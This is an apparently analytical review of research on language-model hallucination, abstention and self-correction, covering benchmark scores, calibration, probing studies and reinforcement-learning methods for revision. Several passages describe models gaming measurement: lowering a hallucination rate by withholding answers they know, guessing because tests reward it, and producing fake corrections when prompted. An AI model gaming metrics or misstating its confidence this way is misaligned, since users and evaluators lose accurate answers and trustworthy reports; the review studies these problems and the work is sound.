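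Suppose Fable 5.1 knew nothing new but answered 36 more questions in every 1,000, all of which Fable 5 had left unanswered, and got 18 right and 18 wrong. Those extra answers would break even under this scoring, but anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one would have been slightly better off with Fable 5. The real change was probably a mixture of new knowledge and extra guessing, which the totals can't separate.

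The change was also small. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 40 in June, but its September figures imply 43 for the same model. Anthropic's safety filters also make the scores harder to interpret, because they pass some questions to another model. In the June test, Claude Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the questions meant for Fable 5.

Results over a longer period support the scaling view better. Fable 5 gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, although its hallucination rate was only moderately lower. Most of the improvement came from knowing more, which left the model fewer questions to guess on. But the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows that knowing more does not guarantee fewer wrong answers, because the model may also guess more often when it does not know the answer.

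### Google's models learn to abstain

Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark in late 2025 with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's. The model hardly ever abstained, and when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time.

Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% and a score of 33, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of roughly 49%. Gemini 4 Argon followed in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, the lowest among the leading models. From Gemini 3 Pro to Argon, wrong answers fell by more than 80%, while right answers fell by only about 7%.

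Argon could not have done this just by abstaining more often at random. Per 1,000 questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave 945 right or wrong answers and Argon gave 575. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld answers at random until it was down to 575, it would have kept 61% of each kind, or about 329 right answers and 246 wrong ones. Argon gave 500 right and 75 wrong. Since Argon had about as much knowledge as its predecessors, it must have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

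Treating each abstention as a flag gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate, but calculating them requires a guess at what share of questions Argon would have answered correctly if it had never abstained. Suppose it was 55%, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Then, ignoring partial answers, Argon withheld 375 of 450 wrong answers and 50 of 550 right ones, a detection rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 9%. If the share was 60%, the rates are 81% and 17%, and under either assumption the result is far better than chance.

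This is good evidence against the strongest form of the distinct-capabilities view, on which a model that gives fluent wrong answers cannot detect that they are wrong. It is weaker evidence that Argon was *better* than Gemini 3 Pro at detecting wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro may have had an equally good internal signal but rarely acted on it. Artificial Analysis does not say what Google changed in training, and the results fit either explanation.

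Argon's caution also meant fewer correct answers. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Astra gave 130 more correct answers and 114 more wrong ones than Argon, and the two models had almost the same score.

### Abstaining more or discriminating better

A hallucination rate depends on how willing a model is to answer and on how well it detects which of its answers would be wrong. For example, two imaginary models might each get 50 of 100 questions right if they had to answer all of them. The first abstains on 80 questions chosen at random and gives ten right answers and ten wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is 11%, because it answers wrongly on ten of the 90 questions it doesn't get right. The second abstains on 45 of the 50 questions it would get wrong and five of the 50 it would get right. It gives 45 right answers and five wrong ones, so its rate is 5/55, or 9%. The rates are close even though the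 second model has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, while the first model's answers are no more reliable than if it had never abstained.

A model that is very small by current standards can therefore have a very low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark. A model that knows almost nothing can get a rate like that by declining almost every question. A program that printed "I don't know" 6,000 times would have had a hallucination rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that its score, also zero, would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

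A model can even lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers it knows. Suppose it gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and abstains on the other 90. Its hallucination rate is 120/210, or 57%. If it also abstains on 100 of the questions it got right, the rate falls to 120/310, or 39%, although it gives the same number of wrong answers. The score is harder to manipulate this way, since it drops by ten points.

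Unfortunately, the overall ranking of models uses the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability, and gives 5% to "non-hallucination", which is one minus the hallucination rate. The model that withholds 100 right answers would lose 1 point on the index for accuracy and gain about 0.9 for hallucinating less. Companies therefore have little reason to train a model to withhold right answers, but the index is a poor guide to whether a model abstains on the right questions.

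The amount of reasoning also affects the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon, a later Google model, has a rate of 4% at its medium reasoning setting and 11% at its high one. Perhaps longer reasoning led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. One can't tell whether any extra answers were worthwhile without knowing how many were correct.

A simple way to separate willingness to answer from discrimination is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence each time. One can then calculate the AUROC, or set a cut-off at any confidence level and count the right and wrong answers above it. According to Artificial Analysis, its prompt for another benchmark, HLE-Diamond, already asks for a confidence score with each answer, but the published results give only the share of correct answers.

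### The leaders at the end of 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions with version 1.1, a set of 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Argon's hallucination rate, for example, was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones a month later. Part of that drop may come from the corrections, because when a model makes few mistakes, faulty questions can account for many of the answers marked wrong.

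Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon, at its high setting, an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place, with 79% accuracy and a score of 67. Those figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy in the table below is also an estimate, calculated from its score of 48 and its hallucination rate of 50%.

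| Model (version 1.1) | Score | Hallucination rate | Right per 1,000 | Wrong per 1,000 | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | about 57% | 790 | about 120 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 11% | 580 | 46 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 50% | about 650 | about 170 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 4% | 480 | 21 | 96% |

Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 gives 210 more right answers per 1,000 questions than Carbon, but also about 74 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. Fable is probably the better model for settling a pub argument, while Carbon is preferable for looking up a drug dose, although a reference book would be safer than either.

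Fable 5.2's lead strongly supports the scaling view in one respect. It gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5, despite a hallucination rate that is probably higher, because it answers more questions correctly. But when it lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not. Argon and Carbon show that this is avoidable. Nobody has yet shown a model that combines Fable's knowledge with Argon's tendency to abstain on this benchmark.

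### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues that helped to inspire AA-Omniscience, argues that models hallucinate because initial training makes some false statements unavoidable and later training rewards guessing.

The first part relies on the inequality between a model's error rate and its misclassification rate, where |V| is the number of plausible valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. The proof uses a classifier with a probability threshold of 1/|E| and a test in which valid statements appear as often as they do in the training text.

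The classifier can fail by accepting errors. If it accepts a share *s* of them, it accepts *s* × |E| errors. The model produces each of these with a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces one of them with a probability of at least *s*.

It can also fail by rejecting valid statements. Suppose it rejects a share *u* of the valid text. If the model's probabilities roughly match the training text, the model must produce statements below the threshold about a share *u* of the time, give or take the miscalibration δ. Few of these can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid statements below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors.

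The two kinds of error add up to at least *s* + *u* − |V|/|E| − δ. Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so *s* + *u* is twice the misclassification rate, which gives the inequality.

The argument depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues expect this after initial training, because training searches for changes that improve the model's predictions. If the model produced the statements above the threshold much too often or too rarely, simply rescaling its probabilities would be one such change.

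The result about facts that occur only once follows from Alan Turing's idea for estimating how much one has not yet seen. Someone might draw birthdays one at a time from a huge pile of biographies in which some people appear many times. If 20% of the draws so far are of people who have appeared only once, about 20% of the next draws will probably be of someone new. A model trained on the first draws can only guess the new people's birthdays.

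This limits what scaling can do. More parameters help a model retain what was in its training text, which fits the finding that larger models are more accurate on AA-Omniscience, but they can't supply a date that the text didn't include. More training text can supply it, but also adds more people who are mentioned only once.

Models can give false answers even when they aren't missing a fact. Kalai and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Inference-time compute can fix that kind of mistake, but it can't recover a missing fact such as a stranger's birthday.

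However, the inequality applies to models that imitate their training text, and a model that has learned to abstain no longer does so. It therefore doesn't set a lower limit on errors for the models that people actually use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The theorem explains why a model is prone to false answers after initial training, but whether it gives them depends on what is done to it afterward.

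### Do tests cause the guessing?

AA-Omniscience illustrates the second part of the explanation, that most tests reward guessing. Ranked by accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro (54%) beats Argon (50%), even though Gemini gives more than five times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a *confidence target* to existing tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 75% sure, and the scoring would make that the best strategy. For a target *t*, a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is three points at 75% and nine at 90%. AA-Omniscience's one-point penalty corresponds to a target of 50%.

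The results since then support part of this account. In November 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was over three times as high as Claude 4.5 Haiku's. A year later, Google had the lowest rates among the leading models, and Anthropic's best model guessed on more than half of the questions it did not get right. Neither company's models shrank or lost most of their knowledge, so such large, quick changes in both directions look much more like a result of how the companies train their models to behave than a result of scale.

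But changing the test is not enough. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better, yet most models guess anyway. A defender of Kalai and colleagues could reply that one line of instructions is unlikely to undo months of training that rewarded guessing, and that the instructions never mention the size of the penalty. A model that answers when it is 30% sure therefore breaks no stated rule, though it would if the instructions set a confidence target of 50%.

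Companies also have reasons unrelated to tests for rewarding guessing. On the original benchmark, Argon gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 42.5% of questions. A user who kept getting that response might switch to a competitor whose model always gave an answer, and may never find out how many of those answers were false.

A more basic objection is that no scoring rule can make a model act on information it lacks. Imagine a model that is right 60% of the time and equally confident in all its answers. It scores best by answering everything under a one-point penalty, which produces 400 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and by answering nothing under a three-point penalty. No penalty will get it to withhold only the wrong answers, because it can't tell which they are. Confidence targets work only for models that can already tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Argon evidently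 can, since it avoided most of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers without losing many of the right ones.

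## Mathematical reasoning: noticing a wrong step while writing it

Each step of a mathematical solution gives the model a chance to notice a mistake before later steps rely on it, whereas a factual answer is often a single name or number with little to inspect.

Early attempts to have models correct their own reasoning went badly. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked models to solve problems, review their solutions and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding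 an error separately from fixing it. Five models were asked for the first wrong step in 2,186 step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.9% of the time, although human markers agreed with each other almost perfectly. When told where the error was, a model could repair wrong solutions while doing little damage to right ones.

### Confidence at the first wrong step

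Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether models notice errors as they make them. The study used four open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, which have roughly 7 to 14.7 billion parameters. After every step, the model had to state its confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Its confidence in the whole solution should fall at the first wrong step and stay low.

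The models made 15,200 attempts at GSM8K problems and moderately hard competition problems. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others, so that every failure was on a problem the model could solve. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions but could not see the stated percentages, then located the first wrong step in 2,017 flawed solutions. On separate solutions that people had already marked, Opus found the exact wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 correct ones. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) had found that models struggled to locate errors even with a reference solution. A strong model of 2026 seems to be much better at this, although the two tests differ.

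At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in the solution so far ranged from 95.1% for Qwen to 99.9% for Phi-4. Qwen's average over entirely correct solutions was only slightly higher, at 95.5%. Llama's confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of its first errors, but also at 4.1% of matching correct steps. The other three models showed such drops at no more than 1.6% of their errors.

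When Theron compared only steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was 0.500 to 0.561, close to chance. The restriction matters because every step from the first error onward counted as off track, so later steps were off track more often. A rule that ignored the mathematics and trusted earlier steps more scored 0.69 to 0.74 across all steps. The models' own confidence in the solution scored 0.50 to 0.60.

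These are small models, and none was trained to reason at length before answering, so the result can't be extended to the leading models of 2026. Phi-4 has twice as many parameters as the smallest models and did no better, but it comes from a different developer and contributed only 66 errors. Theron also didn't ask the models to reassess their unfinished solutions afterwards. They may be able to recognise a bad step when they aren't building on it.

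### How accurate must an outside check be?

In a second experiment, Theron cut solutions off right after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages and let the models continue. With 10% in place of 95%, all four models reached the right answer more often, with gains ranging from 3.7 points (Mistral) to 22.5 points (Phi-4). The 10% figure doesn't show what is wrong, so the models must have responded to the doubt itself.

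But a tag expressing doubt lowered the solve rate when it followed a correct step. The largest drop was 22.8 points, for Llama under a prompt that told models to re-examine earlier steps whenever their confidence in the whole solution was below 50%. Llama went back over its work in 92% of continuations whether the step was right or wrong, so it was responding to the tag rather than detecting errors.

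An outside check that inserts such tags therefore has to be right often enough. If a share *p* of its warnings are right, a warning helps on average when

*p* × (gain after a wrong step) > (1 − *p*) × (loss after a correct step)

so *p* must exceed loss / (gain + loss). The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer with a 95% tag and then with a 10% tag, and the resulting break-even point.

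| Model | Told to re-examine? | From a wrong step | From a correct step | Share of warnings that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 21.2 → 27.5 | 92.6 → 89.1 | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 23.0 → 38.0 | 89.8 → 84.0 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 10.6 → 20.8 | 81.8 → 68.8 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 16.6 → 32.5 | 76.2 → 53.4 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 4.7 → 8.4 | 69.7 → 62.1 | 67.3% |
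| Mistral-7B | Yes | 6.9 → 9.4 | 69.3 → 58.3 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | No | 2.0 → 24.5 | 93.8 → 75.7 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 3.5 → 38.5 | 90.3 → 81.2 | 20.5% |

The check in the earlier example caught 80% of errors and raised false alarms on 5% of correct items, so 64% of its flags were right at an error rate of 10%, and 14% at 1%. Applied to single steps, it would help every model except Mistral at the 10% error rate and make all four worse at 1%. The check can go from useful to harmful as the error rate falls because a false alarm here damages the output instead of just wasting a reviewer's time. This strengthens the scaling view's case for switching off a mediocre check.

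Drops in Llama's confidence would fail the test. They were only about twice as common at errors as at correct steps, so more than a third of all steps would have to be wrong before 56% of the drops marked real errors. A check that runs at every step also has many chances to interrupt sound work. If the first error is at step six and the check has a 5% false alarm rate on each correct step, it will raise at least one false alarm before reaching the error in 23% of solutions.

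The break-even points are rough. They are based on comparing a 10% tag with an artificial 95% tag, and under the plain prompt Llama and Mistral recovered from errors somewhat more often with their own tags than with the 95% tag. Phi-4's figure of 20.5% comes from only 25 wrong and 18 correct starting points, and the loss in that condition could be chance.

Theron concludes that detecting errors is the bottleneck, because the models respond to warnings about errors but fail to produce those warnings on their own. I think this understates how bad the models are at repairing errors.

 

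Even when the text explicitly identified a wrong step, the models reached the right answer only 13% (Mistral) to 43% (Phi-4) of the time. Fresh attempts at the same problems succeeded 42% to 61% of the time. Starting again may well work better than correcting a wrong solution, though the comparison is biased toward fresh attempts because wrong solutions come more often from the harder problems.

### Does Claude catch only 10% of its errors?

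Li's 10% detection rate for Claude, compared with 82% for GPT-3.5, was measured on Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model than Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, so it isn't evidence of how well those models detect errors.

Haiku flagged 15 of 148 wrong solutions (95% confidence interval 6–16%) and GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of 168 (75–87%), a gap too large for chance to explain. But the false alarm rates, meaning how often each model would flag a right solution, are missing. GPT-3.5 also produced 332 right solutions. If it would have flagged 82% of those too, only 34% of its flags would be correct. That equals its error rate, so its flags would be no better than chance at picking out wrong solutions. Haiku's rare flags may or may not be much more reliable.

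The prompt probably lowered detection as well, because it required a verdict before an explanation. A model that doesn't reason before answering therefore had to judge the solution before working anything out. The correction prompt included an instruction to check each step, which may be why Haiku fixed more of its errors than it flagged.

Li also argues that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models at 94%, fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while the other two together fixed 28%. That difference could be chance, since a model with a true rate of 28% would fix five or fewer of 30 errors about one time in eight. With up to three rounds of review, DeepSeek fixed 20%, Haiku 61% and GPT-3.5 68%, a gap too large to be chance. But mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of this gap. If the key were wrong for 1% of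 the 500 problems, those five entries could account for a sixth of DeepSeek's supposed errors but only 3% of GPT-3.5's, and no amount of checking would fix them.

There is little direct evidence that stronger models make deeper errors. Each model classified its own errors, and DeepSeek attributed 22% of its errors to calculation, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5. DeepSeek's three percentages (44%, 33% and 22%) can't be shares of 30 errors, though they would fit nine. The claim is still plausible because Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors were harder for a fixed judge to catch, but Li's data add little further support.

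In Li's experiments, hints about an error's location hurt Haiku and GPT-3.5, but DeepSeek fixed eight errors with them and five without. This doesn't match Li's conclusion that hints hurt every model. The hints were the models' own guesses, so the harm to Haiku and GPT-3.5 doesn't conflict with the finding of Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true locations.

### A signal just after the answer

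A model might register an error internally without reporting it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal error signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used 7,227 trivia questions rather than mathematics because short answers leave no reasoning to recheck. Gemma answered each question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer.

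The researchers read Gemma's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each piece of text, at the line break right after the answer. A model processes text from left to right, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check the answer. The researchers trained a probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict what Gemma would do next.

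When asked to judge its own answers, Gemma rejected 32% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Among the wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would reject with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from Gemma's stated confidence and the probabilities it had given to the words of its answer. Gemma's verdict was therefore largely determined before it was asked for, and its stated confidence reflected only part of it. Because the probe predicted Gemma's verdict rather than whether the answer was correct, its high score doesn't show that Gemma had detected errors in the 68% of wrong answers it accepted.

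Predicting successful corrections was harder. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the replacements were right. The probe identified the correct replacements with an AUROC of 0.614. The outward signals scored 0.475, which is no better than chance. In the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.774 and the outward signals 0.568.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the signal has any effect. When they scrambled Gemma's representation of the answer, the model could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring only the activations at the line break recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Removing only those activations had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same information.

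Theron also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and found its confidence almost useless. Yet the model can evidently judge some of its own work, at least when asked a plain yes-or-no question about a finished factual answer. Whether a similar signal appears at a wrong step of algebra is an open question. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that it does, and that reasoning models have learned to act on it.

### Teaching a model to revise

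The best evidence that models can learn to correct their own errors comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) applied it to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the paper's method, SCoRe, the model answers a problem, is told that there might be an error, and answers again.

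They first tried supervised training on examples of corrections. The model learned to fix the mistakes in the examples but not the different ones it made after training, and it learned to leave its first answer unchanged. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) later found that supervised training on artificial errors also failed, even when the errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

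Ordinary reinforcement learning also tends to produce a model that never revises, because a good first answer followed by no change earns as much reward as a good correction. SCoRe prevents this in two stages. The first rewards the second answer while holding the first close to what the original model would have written. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

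When α is above 1, the model receives a large bonus for correcting a wrong answer and an equally large penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, as percentages of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
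| Supervised, on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning for a single answer | 61.8 | 59.4 | not given | not given |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Reviewing its work lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, so SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The SCoRe model still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from about 10%. On programming problems the improvement was more even. The share of problems changed from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share changed from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

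The third row bears most directly on the two views. Training for a single answer produced the best first answers, yet the model's accuracy still fell by 2.4 points when it reviewed them. Kumar and colleagues tried to give every method the same amount of training, so the difference came from what they rewarded. Here, as the distinct-capabilities view predicts, a better generator was not a better judge of its own work. But developers can use SCoRe to train the missing ability into the same model, with almost no loss of accuracy in its first answers.

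### Planted errors

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, often write "Wait" and change course. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting errors. The same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The *blind spot* is the share of its ability to recover that a model loses when the error seems to be its own:

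blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, recovered from 97% of the user's errors in school-level word problems but only 66% of the same errors in its own reply. The models were evidently able to fix these mistakes but often failed to do so in their own replies.

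In reasoning models the blind spot was small, and sometimes negative. Qwen3-32B recovered from 89% of errors in its own reply with its thinking mode on and 4.5% with it off. The parameters are the same in both modes, so size can't explain the difference. With thinking off, adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the recovery rate to 79%.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The examples used to train ordinary chat models contain almost no corrections, while examples written by reasoning models are full of them. Supervised training on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot by 76%. This result is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that supervised training helped a model correct errors from a fixed set, but not the new errors it made after training.

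Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also found that models, including those not trained in long reasoning, often recovered from planted errors. They infer that reasoning training amplifies an ability models already have.

All these tests, like Li's detection test, include only cases with an error. In Theron's experiments, doubt also made models abandon sound work, so the gain from adding "Wait" to wrong answers doesn't show that adding it to every answer would help.

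### The models' own errors

A planted error is also one that the model might never have made. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared planted errors with models' own. When the researchers planted a false sum in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models, the models openly corrected it in fewer than 6% of GSM8K problems. In 55–78% of cases, however, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right. The same happened on newly written problems, which the models could not have memorised, and when the researchers hid the question so that the models couldn't solve it afresh. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error more often, in 43% of GSM8K problems and 82% of harder ones.

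Without planted errors, the models rarely gave a right final answer after their reasoning had ended wrong. Phan and colleagues found this in no more than 1.9% of all problems, but that total includes the majority that the models solved correctly. Among only the cases where the reasoning ended wrong, the final answer was right between 0% and 11% of the time, which is still far below the figures for planted errors.

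Tsui found something similar with small models that don't reason at length. The models fixed only 4–11% of the errors they had previously made and left uncorrected when those errors appeared in a user's message. The blind spot explains a small part of these models' failure to correct errors, and missing knowledge may explain much of the rest.

Reflection after an answer changes little either. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked every point where a model reached a possible answer in 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models. Over 90% of the reflections that followed either kept a correct answer or repeated the same wrong one. Typically, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17–48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

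These percentages make reflection look worse than it is, because confirming a right answer is not a failure. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time and reflection raises that to 82%, it has corrected a net tenth of the wrong ones. Other studies report worse results. In a small sample in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ fixed none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong ones. *FoE* (2026) prompted reasoning models with signs that their work contained an error. In the solutions that followed a model's first one, 64.2% of the responses were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals to correct.

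Errors that survive until a model reaches an answer are ones it failed to notice along the way. If a model writes 17 × 4 = 66 and changes it to 68 before reaching a total, its first answer will be right, and Kang and colleagues will count no correction. In their training experiment, models trained on solutions with more reflection scored 4.05 points higher, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues think the extra reflections taught the models more ways to solve each problem, but catching more errors before the first answer would produce the same result.

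Outside mathematics, *When to Intervene?* (2026) counted how often agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) recovered from errors during tasks. They recovered without help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in computer tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors on the web. On tasks that both models attempted, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than the older Claude 3.7's. Agents get feedback that a model writing out algebra lacks, such as seeing the wrong window after a wrong click.

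## Does self-monitoring improve with model size?

On AA-Omniscience, larger open-weight models did not consistently guess less, but guessing also depends on how willing a model is to answer. Other studies have tested self-monitoring more directly by asking models of several sizes to judge their own work.

### Asking a model whether it knows

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, almost entirely without post-training, using two measures.

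To measure P(True), the researchers gave the model its own answer to a question and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to "(A)". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. The researchers had the model answer each question 30 times and trained an extra output to predict the share it got right. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

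Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew as models got larger. The AUROC of P(IK) also tended to rise with size, even on kinds of questions absent from its training data. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that checking was improving faster than answering, as one would expect if better generators are better judges.

But P(True) usually stayed close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt. P(IK) also transferred unevenly. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on school-level word problems. For models of every size, small models' answers were easier to judge than large models' answers. As a model grows, it therefore gets better at judging answers, but its own answers become harder to judge.

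### Calibration before and after post-training

Later work found that a model doesn't have to be large to be well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models (those without post-training) were well calibrated when they answered directly, and their calibration didn't differ significantly with size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

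Their explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' reason for expecting little miscalibration after initial training, which is that correcting it would improve the model's predictions. A small model can be well calibrated by assigning low confidence more often. Post-training that rewards preferred answers gives no such incentive to correct miscalibration, and many post-trained models were overconfident.

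*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares a small and a large model from each of three families on multiple-choice questions, before and after post-training. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is the post-trained model's calibration error divided by its share of wrong answers.

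| Model | Wrong answers after post-training | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Error after ÷ wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 7 | 17 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21% | 6 | 11 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 4 | 24 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17% | 4 | 14 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 6 | 42 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 10 | 25 | 0.96 |

After post-training, the larger model in each family is better calibrated, mainly because it has fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about. The ratio of calibration error to the share of wrong answers, which would be 1 for a model that was certain of every answer, barely changes with size. Post-training also matters more than size here, since each small base model is better calibrated than the large post-trained model from the same family.

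Whether a bias grows or shrinks with model size can depend on how researchers measure confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. Measured with P(True), this bias fell from 16 points in the small Qwen model to 7 in the large one. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage instead, it rose from 20 points to 35.

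### How much a model gains from judging its own answers

Calibration doesn't show whether a model can pick out its errors. *Mind the Gap* uses a closer measure, the *generation-verification gap*, which is the gain in accuracy when a model discards the answers it judges to be wrong.

In the paper's example, a model answers a question about babysitting wages five times and gets it right three times, an accuracy of 60%. It then rejects two answers, one wrong and one right. Two of the remaining three are right, so accuracy rises to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points. The *relative gap* divides this by the room for improvement:

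relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Filtering removed 6.7 percentage points from a 40% error rate, a relative gap of about 17%. A model that went from 90% to 93.3% accuracy would have a gap half as large in percentage points but a relative gap of 33%, because its initial error rate was only 10%.

Only the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, and only with some methods of checking. On GSM8K's school-level word problems, the gaps with one method were 3.4, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points as Qwen-2 models grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The largest model was by far the best judge, adding 24.9 points when it filtered the smallest model's answers. It added only 2.4 points when it filtered its own, because it made fewer errors and they were harder to detect.

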